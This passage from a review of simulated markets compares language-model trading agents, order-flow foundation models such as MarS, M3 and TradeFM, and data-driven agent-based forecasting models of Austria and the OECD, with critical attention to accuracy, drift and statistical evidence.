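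The cause seems to be that the model sold at peaks. In one run, the language-model traders sold 291 times and bought 102 times when the price was at a new high. In a separate test, GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 cases when a share had made a profit and reached a new high, and bought in 90 of 100 when the share had made a loss and reached a new low. Human investors also tend to sell winners and keep losers, but the design forces an agent that doesn't sell to buy more, which is a stronger reaction than keeping the shares.

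### SUM

Cao and colleagues divide the work differently in their own simulator, SUM, short for Semantic-Utility Model. It has three types of retail investor. Value investors compare a share's price with the company's accounts, momentum investors follow trends, and noise investors react to mood. Once a day, for each type and each stock, the language model reads the news and forum posts and returns a few scores between −1 and 1. All investors of that type share the scores. Each investor then combines them with market data in a formula, adds some random noise of their own, and arrives at an expected return $\mu$. Another formula sets the size of the order as a share of the investor's wealth:

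$$z = w\tanh\left(\frac{\mu}{\gamma}\right)$$

The maximum share of wealth that value investors want to trade, $w$, is 0.6, and $\gamma$ measures caution. With an expected return of 0.05, an investor with $\gamma = 0.04$ wants to trade 51 per cent of their wealth, while one with $\gamma = 0.12$ wants to trade 24 per cent. The investor's cash and holdings of stock then limit the order.

#### Does caution reduce order size?

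Written descriptions of caution are much less dependable. Cao and colleagues gave StockAgent and TwinMarket investors five descriptions, from very tolerant of risk to very averse, and kept everything else the same. Orders usually shrank as the descriptions became more cautious, but in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step towards caution raised the average order. The average order from StockAgent's value investors rose from 0.26 to 2.10 per cent of their wealth between the two most cautious descriptions, and the average from TwinMarket's rose from 0.91 to 3.65 per cent between the first and third. Each average covers only ten decisions, so some reversals may be chance. But in 44 per cent of comparisons, rewording a description without changing its meaning changed the investors' actions by more than repeated runs normally differ.

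In SUM, order size fell at every step for all three types. That was almost guaranteed, because $\gamma$ is in the denominator. The test shows that the control works, which matters to a regulator who wants to simulate more cautious investors, but it isn't evidence that real investors follow the formula.

#### Cost and accuracy

SUM's great advantage is that it uses few tokens. For the same five stocks and six trading days as in the StockAgent run, three types of investor need $3 \times 5 \times 6 = 90$ shared readings, however many investors there are. SUM used about 0.534 million tokens throughout the range from 50 to 1,000 investors. StockAgent used 36.9 million for 500 investors and TwinMarket used 38.4 million, each about 70 times as many. SUM's total includes the tokens for an institutional investor, which the other two totals leave out.

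The researchers then compared an index of the five simulated share prices with the real index. Both started at 1,000, and the table gives the typical error over the six days, so an error of 22.2 is about 2.2 per cent.

| Retail investors | SUM | StockAgent | TwinMarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9 | 35.8 | 31.0 |
| 100 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 34.6 |
| 1,000 | 33.0 | Not run | Not run |

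SUM did best at each size where all three ran, but every number comes from a single run. Its error rose by 10.8 points between 500 and 1,000 investors, which is more than its lead over StockAgent at 500. Without repeat runs, we can't tell whether the larger population caused the rise or results vary that much anyway. The comparison also lacks a simple benchmark, such as a forecast that the index stays at 1,000.

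A longer comparison covered 50 Chinese stocks over the first half of 2025. Daily returns in SUM had a correlation of 0.264 with real returns, compared with 0.250 for StockAgent, 0.201 for TwinMarket and −0.089 for a rule-based simulator. Over 117 trading days, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so SUM's lead over StockAgent is too small to distinguish from chance. Cao and colleagues also disclose that they chose the metrics and the SUM runs after looking at the results. SUM had 1,000 investors, while the other two language-model simulators had 500. Another SUM run over the same months had a correlation of −0.130.

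The institutional investor in the language-model simulators received the next trading day's news in advance, and the half-year runs also received real market prices once a week. The positive correlation is therefore not a forecast, and some of the match with reality may come from this information.

The run with the negative correlation did better on clustered volatility. The correlation between one day's absolute return and the next was 0.173 in SUM and 0.151 in the real market. But the correlation between volume and the size of returns was only 0.07, below the 0.2 threshold in Cao and colleagues' own checklist.

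Individual differences seemed to matter little. Giving all investors the same initial caution and noise settings raised the index error for April 2025 only from 55.0 to 56.9, again in one run. Because the value investors share the language model's reading of the news, they all start from the same mistake if it misreads a headline. This is a serious weakness for studying panics, because researchers can't tell from the simulation whether investors are reacting to each other or to the same misreading.

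### Language models and human traders

Experiments with human subjects offer a better test, because researchers can put people and language models in the same market and know what the share is worth. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a market that often produces bubbles. Traders start with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earns 5 per cent and a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. At that price, a share's average return equals the return on cash, because $0.7/0.05 = 14$.

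Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six language models, with 20 copies of the same model trading in each, and compared them with 19 markets of human traders. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 units away from the asset's fundamental value of 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed within about one unit of it, and GPT-3.5, which strayed furthest of the models, was typically only 5 away. Final wealth also varied less among the models than among people. One of three markets that mixed all six models produced a bubble, but its peak was lower than in the human markets. Henning and colleagues concluded that the models were too rational to stand in for human traders, even in a pilot study.

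*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, reached a similar conclusion about herding. It repeated classic experiments on whether people ignore their own information and copy others. The AI agents mostly relied on their own information, though explicit guidance could lead them to copy others.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) reports more lifelike results, but compares its traders with financial theory instead of human subjects. Its simulated stock market has an order book and traders with different strategies, information and wealth. The agents followed their assigned strategies consistently, and the market showed bubbles and slow reactions to information. The paper is better evidence that such traders can be controlled than that they behave like people, since a trader who reliably follows an assigned strategy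 may be nothing like an investor who changes their mind. The paper also finds that prompts can make traders act alike and affect the market's stability, so some of the instability may come from how the modeller words the prompts.

#### Some models do form bubbles

The 2025 finding that models are too rational doesn't hold for all of them. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in another well-known experiment. Six participants each forecast the price of a share for 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The average forecast then determines the price:

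$$p_t = \frac{1}{1.05}\left(\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1} + 3\right)$$

Here $\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is the average forecast for the next period, 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5 per cent interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a shared optimistic forecast nearly comes true.

Five of the six human groups in the original experiment produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Among the language models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept prices at or near 60. Five others formed bubbles in some or all of their runs, and the remaining seven neither stayed near 60 nor formed bubbles. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, matched people most closely, but its bubbles formed in about 7 periods, compared with 16 for people, and took about 9 periods to lose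 half their height, compared with 3. It formed no bubbles with its reasoning switched off.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model must be capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend but not so capable that it calculates the fundamental value. This would explain why studies with different models disagree. It also means a modeller can get a calm market or a crash by choosing the model, so neither result is strong evidence about real investors unless the modeller first compares the model's behaviour with people's.

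Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. When six different models traded together, about half of 50 runs with the same setup produced a bubble, although only two of the models formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Some bubbles appeared only after 25 calm periods. The calm models don't necessarily steady the others. In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash stopped forecasting 60 and began to follow the trend. Gemini 3 Flash earned more by predicting the others' forecasts, which made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller. Testing a model only with copies of itself therefore can't show how it will behave in a mixed market.

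### Switching trading style

Many models of financial markets depend on investors who switch between following trends and buying on fundamental value. When more of them follow trends, booms and crashes grow. Li and colleagues tested whether language-model traders switch for the reasons that behavioural finance gives. Using four language models, they simulated 32 traders buying and selling five American stocks through 2024. Every ten trading days, each trader reviewed its results and could change style. For each of four tendencies, the researchers prompted half of the traders to have it and compared them with the other half.

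| Tendency in the prompt | Expected behaviour | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the current style after a loss | All four |
| Herding | Move to the more popular style | Qwen-2.5-72B |
| Comparing wealth | Move to the style that would have earned more | GPT-4o-mini |
| Noticing mispricing | Move to fundamentals when price and value diverge | None |

The results for loss aversion are strong. The two isolated successes are less convincing because both had a p-value of 0.04, and one false positive at that level wouldn't be surprising among the twelve tests in the last three rows. A rule-based model passed all four tests, but its rules came from the same theory that the tests check.

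Since the prompts described the tendencies, the experiment measured how well language models follow such descriptions, as Cao and colleagues did for caution. It didn't measure whether the models have these tendencies without prompting, or how often real investors switch. The traders also bought and sold at recorded prices, so their orders couldn't move the market and a wave of switching couldn't start a boom. For simulating such a boom, the safer design at present is for the language model to interpret the news and for the modeller to write the switching rule in code and calibrate it on brokerage records. Models of order flow, which learn from recorded orders, avoid the problem because they don't represent individual investors.

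## Market models trained on recorded orders

Researchers can also simulate a market by using one model to generate all traders' orders, instead of simulating each trader. Electronic exchanges record every order they receive, and a model trained on that record can generate further orders, much as a language model continues a text.

### From one order to the next

*MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a market simulator from Microsoft Research that runs on what it calls a Large Market Model. The simulator turns each order into a single token that combines the order's type (buy, sell or cancel) with one of 32 price ranges, one of 32 size ranges and one of 16 ranges for the time since the last order. The model's vocabulary therefore has $3 \times 32 \times 32 \times 16 = 49{,}152$ possible tokens.

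A matching engine then fills the order by the exchange's usual rules, which leaves 30 shares on sale at $10.10. The model's input includes the state of the book as well as the orders, so the next prediction takes the missing 70 shares into account:

$$x_{i+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, b_1, \dots, x_i, b_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is order $i$ and $b_i$ is the accompanying state of the book. The program draws the next order from these probabilities and repeats the loop. Training uses the same loss as Centaur. Users can insert their own orders at any point, and the engine matches them like any others.

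A second model in MarS predicts a whole minute of trading at a time. It represents the minute as a small picture, with price along one side, order size along the other and a colour for each type of order. This lets a user steer the simulation with a request such as "sharp drop". A language model writes code that finds similar episodes in past data, and these episodes guide the pictures the second model generates. Steering raised the correlation between simulated and target price paths from 0.23 to 0.47, but the correlation fell to 0.33 when the simulation also had to respond to inserted orders.

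### Scale and realism

Li and colleagues used orders for the 500 most heavily traded Chinese stocks from 2017 to 2023. The paper reports a dataset of 16 billion orders, though its scaling chart refers to 32 billion. The order model ranged from 2 million to 1.02 billion parameters and the minute-by-minute model from 150 million to 3 billion. Both improved steadily with more data and parameters.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, put a formula to this trend. They trained five sizes of a similar model on up to 31.9 billion orders for 800 Chinese stocks, and the loss on unseen orders followed

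$$L = 5.37 + \frac{1.60}{M^{0.38}} + \frac{1.00}{D^{0.31}}$$

where $M$ is millions of parameters and $D$ is billions of training orders. For the largest model, with 1.27 billion parameters, this gives about 5.82. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among 336 equally likely orders, from a vocabulary of 32,768. With unlimited data and parameters the formula gives 5.37, or about 215 equally likely orders. Most of the uncertainty about the next order would therefore remain however large the model became.

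To test realism, Li and colleagues generated 11,591 stretches of trading and checked them for eleven stylised facts. Nine appeared in both the real and the simulated data. The other two, including the tendency of volatility to rise after prices fall, were missing from both, which suggests that the model had learned from its data. The real and simulated distributions overlapped by 96 per cent for one-minute returns and 91 per cent for five-minute returns.

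The simulator can also forecast price movements. Li and colleagues ran it 128 times from each starting point and combined the results to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay flat. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Microsoft Research's project web page, *MarS*, reports accuracy of 66.2 per cent one minute ahead and 57.9 per cent five minutes ahead. DeepLOB, an older neural network built for such forecasts, reached 58.3 and 47.3 per cent.

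Forecasting by simulating every order takes a lot of computation because the model has to run once per order. *LOBERT* (2025) avoids this by using a model that reads the order stream without generating it. *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (2026) adapts a 300-million-parameter generator to predict the bitcoin price directly, because the next order arrives before a trader's own order can reach the exchange.

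### How generated orders drift

Like Centaur, an order model learns from real histories but must continue from its own output in a simulation, so small errors can build up. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured this for five generators by comparing generated and real data on features such as the gap between the best prices, the waiting time between orders and the number of shares in the book. Errors grew with the length of the run in every model. A trained classifier could still distinguish the best one, LOBS5, from the real market. It scored 0.83 on sequences of Google's order book, where 0.5 would mean it couldn't tell generated from real and 1 that it always could.

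One cause of drift is the way the model represents prices. Many generators, including MarS, record an order's price relative to the current midpoint between the best offers. In a simulation, that midpoint comes from earlier generated orders, so an error in one order shifts the prices of those that follow. Zhang and colleagues tested this by encoding and decoding real orders. The worst 1 per cent of orders were off by at least 123 price steps with the true midpoint and at least 764 with the simulated one. M3 instead measures prices from the day's fixed opening price. In a version of the test without the true midpoint, its worst 1 per cent were off by at least 28 steps.

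M3 still drifted. The table shows the gap between simulated and real returns, in hundredths of a per cent, for M3 and for a program that drew each order at random from typical frequencies.

| Time ahead | M3 | Random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.50 | 3.03 |
| 20 seconds | 2.35 | 3.54 |
| 60 seconds | 5.18 | 5.33 |
| 120 seconds | 8.96 | 8.16 |

After one minute the model had almost no advantage, and after two the random orders were closer to the real market.

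*TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) reported better results from a JPMorgan model with 524 million parameters, trained on more than 9,000 American stocks. The distance between its simulated returns and real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.013 at ten seconds to 0.043 at two minutes, compared with 0.43 for random orders. The two studies used different markets and calibrated their random orders differently, and these differences may explain as much of the gap in results as the models do. Each TradeFM run covered only 1,024 orders and cancellations, which is two to five minutes of trading in a busy stock.

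In *MarketGPT*, Wheeler and Varner (2024) report that their model kept the main features of order flow even after the real orders it started from had dropped out of its context. But a model can keep features such as typical order sizes while its price drifts. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five generators for about 40,000 messages (orders, cancellations and trades) on the stock of the chipmaker AMD. The real price hardly moved on average over the same windows, but the average simulated change ranged from a rise of 9 cents to a fall of $2.51, depending on the generator.

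### Adding a large order

A simulator that trading firms can use must react when someone trades in it. An investor who buys a large block of shares usually splits it into many small orders, and the price rises as they go through. Across many real markets, the rise roughly follows the square-root law:

$$I = Y \sigma \sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

$I$ is the price change, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, $Q$ the number of shares bought, $V$ the day's trading volume and $Y$ a constant of about 0.5. If buying 1 per cent of a day's volume moves the price by 10 cents, buying 4 per cent moves it by 20.

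Li and colleagues had a simple trading program buy different amounts in MarS, in 30-second instalments over five minutes. Over 624,000 simulated runs, they compared the price with what it would have been without the program. The impact followed the square-root law, under which impact grows with the square root of order size. Zhang and colleagues did a similar test with M3, using orders of 0.1 to 1 per cent of daily volume. The fitted exponent was 0.52 for buying and 0.42 for selling, compared with 0.5 in the law. Neither model was instructed to follow the law, so this is good evidence that order records contain enough information for a model to learn a realistic response to orders of ordinary size.

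Nigmatulin and colleagues object that such tests mix two effects. A buyer who takes the cheapest shares raises the price mechanically, even if nobody reacts. The rest of the impact comes from other traders' reactions, which only the model can generate. They therefore ran each experiment twice, and in the second run the engine filled the inserted orders but the model never received them. They tested five generators on five American stocks by inserting 100 small orders, which made up a tenth of all orders to trade immediately.

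| | Real markets | Five generators |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | About 0.5 | 0.63 to 1.21 |
| Constant $Y$, four stocks in the training data | About 0.5 | 1.7 to 19 |
| Constant $Y$, one stock outside it | About 0.5 | 12 to 50 |
| Price after the buying stops | Loses a third to a half of the rise | No credible fall |

In all 25 combinations, the price moved at least three times as far when the model's input included the orders. The generators therefore react to a large trader, but too strongly. With an exponent of 0.9, buying 4 per cent of daily volume would move the price by 35 cents instead of 20. For AMD, four of the five simulated prices ended above their level when the buying stopped. A firm that used such a simulator to decide how to split an order could choose a schedule that is expensive in the real market.

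Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the models' memory is too short. For the price to fall back, a model needs a reference point from before the purchase, and three of the models were trained on windows of only 500 messages. Two versions with 4,000-message windows did no better, but even those are much shorter than a whole purchase of AMD shares, which takes about 40,000 messages. Nigmatulin and colleagues did not test M3 or MarS. Zhang and colleagues measured impact only when the buying ended, so their result doesn't show whether M3's price would fall back afterwards.

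Realism scores did not reliably predict performance on this test. On Google's stock, the generators that resembled real data most closely tended to have exponents nearer 0.5, but on Microsoft's the relationship was reversed.

Another approach is to specify the market's response to trades by hand. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) starts from a statistical model in which the chance of each kind of order depends on the queues in the book. After a large purchase ends, that model continues as if nothing had happened, so the paper adds a feedback rule that makes the price rise more slowly as the purchase continues and partly fall back once it ends.

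### Large traders and new rules

A generator learns how orders followed each other under past conditions, but inserting an order is an intervention. In the records, heavy buying often coincides with good news or with other buyers acting on the same information, which is partly why the price keeps rising. A model that has learned this association may respond to an inserted order as if there were news behind it, which may be part of why the simulated impact is too large.

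The problem gets worse further from the training data. The square-root law holds in that data, so a model that passes the test has learned how prices usually respond to ordinary orders. It has no examples of a fund selling ten times more than anyone has sold before, so it would have to extrapolate. The stock outside the training data required milder extrapolation, and the generators overstated its price response the most.

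Rule changes are harder still to simulate because, as the Lucas critique holds, people change their behavior when the rules change. MarS lets users change the matching rules, so a user could raise the smallest price step from one cent to five, and the engine would apply the new rule correctly. But the model would still generate orders based on the behavior of traders used to one-cent steps. Similarly, a model trained on Nasdaq records from before its switch to pennies would have had no examples of traders outbidding each other by a cent.

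The builders' first reply is that these models learn something about how markets work. Li and Cucuringu (2026), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model for Limit Order Books*, examined a small generator trained on eight American stocks. They found that its internal state tracks the imbalance between buying and selling, although nobody had trained it to report this. When they pushed that state towards more buying, the predicted orders changed accordingly, and a stronger push had a larger effect. This shows that the model uses the imbalance to make its predictions. But the imbalance is present on every trading day, so the result does not show that the model could predict how a market would respond to a new rule.

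The second reply is that the models transfer to unfamiliar markets. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues tested TradeFM, which was trained only on American trading, on orders from Japan and China. China limits how far a price can move in a day, and Japan uses auctions that match orders in batches. TradeFM's predictions became only moderately worse. But the Chinese orders came from traders who had long since adapted to the limits, so the test doesn't show whether the model could predict how American traders would respond if the United States introduced such limits.

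The builders' best argument is that the alternatives are also flawed. Trading firms usually test strategies on a replay of past orders, which can't react to new ones and showed no response to the inserted orders in the impact benchmark. Experiments with real money are slow and costly. A generator with a flawed response may still be more useful than either, provided its users know how large the error is. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues say they have not yet validated TradeFM for stress tests or for training trading programs, and Microsoft Research describes MarS as research and not a product.

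An artificial market may allow a better test of extrapolation. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) trains order models on data from simulators whose rules the researchers know. They could change one of those rules and compare a model's predictions with the simulator's new behavior, which nobody can do with a real exchange.

### Choosing between orders and agents

The two kinds of simulated market suit different questions.

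| Question | Better tool | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Is it cheaper to buy this block in five minutes or in an hour? | Order model | Its price response may be several times too strong |
| Was trading in this stock unusual last week? | Order model | Unusual trading need not be manipulation |
| What if the smallest price step rises to five cents? | Agents | Someone has to know how traders would adapt |
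| What if investors become more cautious? | Agents | Prompts that describe caution work unreliably |

Order models work at the scale of seconds and individual orders, where records are plentiful. Investors in simulators such as StockAgent and SUM decide about once a day, which is far too coarse for the first question.

A model can detect unusual trading without extrapolating, because it only has to represent normal conditions. Li and colleagues compared the gap between the best buying and selling prices in simulated and real trading for ten stocks that the Chinese regulator had found to be manipulated. The distributions overlapped by 87.0 per cent before the manipulation, 83.5 per cent during it and 87.3 per cent afterwards. This drop is small, though in the expected direction, and the researchers treat it only as a first signal for investigators. To judge how useful the signal is, a regulator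 would need to know how often the overlap falls that far in stocks that nobody is manipulating.

Agents suit the last two questions because a modeller can change what a trader knows, believes or is allowed to do, which is impossible in an order model because it has no separate traders. This advantage depends on the agents responding as people do, and the evidence that language-model traders do so is weak.

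Some designs combine learned models with agent-based ones. *Controllable Financial Market Generation with Diffusion Guided Meta Agent* (2024) uses a learned model to steer an agent-based model, which generates the orders. TradeFM was trained on the order histories of individual participants as well as whole markets, so a modeller could use it to simulate one ordinary trader in a market of agents. The modeller could then write rules for the few traders whose behaviour a new policy would change, and use TradeFM for the background trading.

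## Using simulated economies to forecast

Order models can forecast a share price a few minutes ahead. Growth, inflation and unemployment over the next year depend on what households and firms earn, spend, hire and borrow, so economists who simulate them model both as agents. The most developed of these simulations still use hand-written rules. Until about ten years ago, economists built such simulations only to reproduce stylised facts in an invented economy. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call a model "data-driven" only if it takes some characteristic of every agent from data or follows a real time series from one period to the next. A model that does both can start from a particular country in a particular quarter, and anyone can later check its forecast against what happened.

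### One agent for every Austrian

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated Austria at full size. For the last quarter of 2010, the model has 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million inactive ones, about 600,000 firms in 62 industries, a bank, a central bank and a government. The number of people comes from the census, the number of firms from business registers, and the tax rates from government accounts. The fixed proportions of materials each firm uses come from input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The simulated economy's GDP in its starting quarter therefore exactly matches the official figure.

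The agents' rules are simple. A firm plans its output with

$$Q_i(t) = D_i(t-1)\,\big(1+\gamma(t)\big)$$

where $D_i(t-1)$ is last quarter's demand for its product and $\gamma(t)$ is the growth it expects in the whole economy. A bakery that had orders for 10,000 loaves and expects growth of 0.5 per cent plans 10,050. If it has flour for only 9,900, it bakes 9,900. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income, about 94 per cent, on consumption.

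All agents take their growth expectation from the same small statistical model:

$$\log Y(t) = \alpha \log Y(t-1) + \beta$$

$Y$ is total output, and the agents re-estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ every quarter. Economists call this a first-order autoregression, or AR(1).

Each simulated quarter begins with these expectations and with random shocks to exports, imports, government spending and the rest of the euro area. Firms then borrow, hire and produce, and customers pick firms at random, with a higher chance of picking those that are large or have low prices. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt. Its workers lose income, its suppliers lose a customer, and the bank writes off the loan and may lend less, so one failure can cause others.

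Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times from each starting point, up to three years ahead, and used the average as the forecast. The spread of the runs gives a range around the forecast, but as with Park's hundred simulated elections, that range does not reflect errors that all the runs share.

### Accuracy against other models

The researchers started the model from each of 39 successive quarters, from 2010 to 2019, and compared its errors with those of four other models. The simplest, an AR(1), predicts each series from its own last value. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series from each other's last values, and a vector error correction model (VECM) also pulls them back towards their long-run relationships. The fourth is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type many central banks use, in which households and firms make the best possible choices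 given their expectations. The table shows the typical error for GDP in per cent, calculated from the paper's percentage comparisons.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |

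After three years, the agent-based model and a one-line AR(1) both had about half the VAR's error. The VECM, which has no agents and no economic theory of behaviour, did best at every horizon. Across five variables and five horizons, the agent-based model differed significantly from the AR(1) only once, by 1.5 per cent, and chance would produce about one such result in 25 comparisons.

Even the large gap to the VAR was not statistically significant, because the test period contains only about three non-overlapping three-year stretches. The test also used final, revised data. Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late, so nobody could have started this model in 2012 with the figures used in the test. Poledna and colleagues say that a test with the data available at the time has yet to be done.

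Matching a central-bank type of model is still an achievement for a method that had produced hardly any testable forecasts before, and the simulation also gives results for each industry. But Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) point out a simple explanation for the match in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*: the agents' expectations are themselves AR(1) forecasts. The simulated economy mostly follows the trend that its agents estimated. If every firm expects growth of 0.4 per cent and has the capacity, every firm produces 0.4 per cent more, incomes rise to match, and the extra goods are sold.

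Di Domenico and colleagues rebuilt the model and varied its population size. With one agent for every 100,000 Austrians, or about 90 simulated people, its GDP forecasts were 9.0 per cent better than an AR(1) one quarter ahead and 4.9 per cent worse three years ahead. With one agent for every Austrian, they were 7.8 per cent better and 2.9 per cent worse. The researchers attribute the similar results to how alike the agents are. All agents share one expectation, firms in the same industry share one production recipe, and buyers find sellers easily. Making the agents more varied could make their number matter, though the researchers warn that the extra friction might also make the forecasts worse.

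They also applied the model to Italy, where it did not predict the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. Its forecasts soon returned to the same average growth whether they started in a boom or a recession. When the agents estimated their rule on growth rates instead of levels, the error in forecasting GDP one quarter ahead fell by 28.7 per cent, but forecasts two and three years ahead got worse.

*Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) reports that a later model, of the euro area, predicts the onset of the Great Recession without any outside shock. That would be an ability Italy's version lacked. But economists who build a model today know which mechanisms mattered in 2008, so the next recession will be a better test of the model.

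### Thirty-eight countries

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) ran a wider test in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*. They extended the Austrian model with a housing market, several banks, and households that differ in income and wealth, then applied it to all 38 OECD countries, most of them rich. Each agent represents 1,000 real ones. Unlike the Austrian model, this one has free parameters, and the researchers fitted seven of them to data from 1990 to early 2013 using neural posterior estimation and a related method. They then forecast from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017.

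An AR(1) model had a typical GDP error of 0.7 per cent at one quarter and 1.1 per cent at three years. The version calibrated with neural posterior estimation had errors 41 per cent smaller at one quarter and 62 per cent smaller at three years. The original version, run for the same countries, was 3 and 10 per cent worse than the AR(1), respectively. In 33 of the 38 countries, the new version beat the original across all starting dates and variables.

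These are large gains, and results from 38 countries are much better evidence than results from one. But the benchmarks are weak. The original model usually forecast GDP less accurately than the AR(1), which was the only statistical model in the test, although a VECM had done clearly better in Austria.

The scoring may also favour the new model because it uses the typical error of single runs, not the error of their average. Suppose one model's runs are right on average but scatter by about a point, while another's are always half a point too high. The second model scores better, with an error of 0.5 against 1, but a forecaster who averages many runs should prefer the first. Wiese and colleagues also report medians over countries and dates so that outliers don't distort the figures, but a forecaster's customers care a good deal about outliers such as severe recessions.

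The model has three settings that let a firm respond to its own situation, by forming expectations of its own growth, by raising prices when demand for its products is strong, and by raising them when its costs rise. In all 38 countries, calibration produced the best forecasts with all three switched off. This fits the Austrian finding that the number of agents makes no difference. Switching off the settings seems harmless for forecasting total GDP, but it removes the firm behavior needed to study how a jump in gas prices would spread from chemical firms to their customers.

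### Forecasts from a single table

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, Jaraiz (2026) goes to the other extreme and asks how little a forecast needs. His model has about 2,000 workers, who organise themselves into some 340 firms. Its only data on a country are the size of the workforce, the normal rate of unemployment and one year's input–output table for 64 industries. Firms appear where demand is unmet and disappear when their wealth falls below zero, while prices and wages adjust by half a per cent a month. After 20 to 25 simulated years, the economy resembles the one described in the table. The program then withdraws its subsidies, and growth over the next 12 simulated months is the forecast for the following year.

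Jaraiz highlights his model's average error of 0.42 percentage points for Austria in five "normal" years, slightly better than seven professional institutions. The next table compares his model with a forecaster who predicts 2 per cent growth every year. Jaraiz gives that forecaster's error for Austria's normal years, and the other errors follow from the growth rates he lists.

| Years forecast, 2011 to 2019 | Average error of the model (points) | Always guessing 2% |
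|---|---|---|
| Austria, five normal years | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Austria, all nine years | 1.22 | About 0.8 |
| Sweden, seven normal years | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Sweden, all nine years | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Germany, all nine years | 3.68 | 0.95 |

The model beats the constant guess only in Austria's normal years, and a forecaster can't know in advance which years those will be. Over all nine years, the International Monetary Fund's error for Austria was 0.79 points. Jaraiz replies that his model estimates what an economy would do without disturbances, so its error in a crisis year measures the size of the disturbance. That would be useful if the estimates were reliable, but for Germany they were too high in all nine years. He suspects this is because a single country's table treats foreign demand as given, and he proposes linking the tables of trading partners.

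The paper also has its own figure of "33 of 37 countries", which counts those where the simulated economy settles down at all and doesn't measure accuracy. Among 15 countries whose 2011 forecasts Jaraiz lists, the errors ranged from 0.03 points for Australia to 8.34 for the Czech Republic.

### A shared tool for central banks

Until recently, researchers who wanted to test such claims had to work with slow or private code. *BeforeIT.jl*, a free software package from the Bank of Italy, makes the Austrian model available to everyone. Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) report that it simulates a three-month quarter with 8 million agents 43 times faster than the original program. The package includes calibration files for all 27 European Union countries, so a user can change one rule and test the effect in each country.

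In the package's own example of such a test, a variant whose agents form expectations from growth rates made one-year-ahead forecasts from 2010 to 2019. It did notably better than a simple autoregression on investment in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression often did better on GDP and inflation. Together with the Austrian results, this suggests that rule-based agents currently add little to forecasts of the headline figures.

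### Economies run by language models

*EconAgent*, published by Li, Gao and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known attempt to simulate a whole economy's households with a language model. Each month, the model decided how willing each of 100 agents was to work and what share of their money to spend, while code handled wages, prices, taxes and interest. Over 20 simulated years, the economy reproduced two textbook patterns: wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and unemployment fell when output grew.

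This put language-model economies at roughly the stage rule-based ones were at before they became data-driven. The simulation did not start from the state of a real country in a given quarter, so it made no forecast that anyone could check. Both regularities also appear in introductory textbooks, and so in the model's training text.

Repeating the Austrian exercise with a language model would cost about $183 million per forecast, at StockAgent's 3,441 tokens per decision and $1 per million tokens. Each forecast would require 53 billion decisions, because nearly 8.9 million people would each decide once a quarter for 12 quarters, in 500 runs. With one agent per 1,000 people, a forecast would cost about $183,000, and testing forecasts from 39 starting quarters would cost about $7 million.

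Using a language model to simulate only the expectations takes much less computation. The Austrian model gives every household and firm the same expectation, while real households disagree widely about inflation. A language model could supply a different expectation for each type of household, and code could simulate the rest. General models give a narrow range of answers, so they would understate the disagreement, but a single shared expectation leaves it out entirely.

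Other researchers have simulated expert forecasters. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Hansen, Horton and colleagues built personas from the characteristics of real participants in a long-running American survey and gave them the economic data available at the time. The simulated forecasts resembled the human ones and were often more accurate, especially at longer horizons. If these results hold for quarters not covered by the model's training data, a central bank could consult such a panel daily instead of quarterly.

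### Look-ahead leakage

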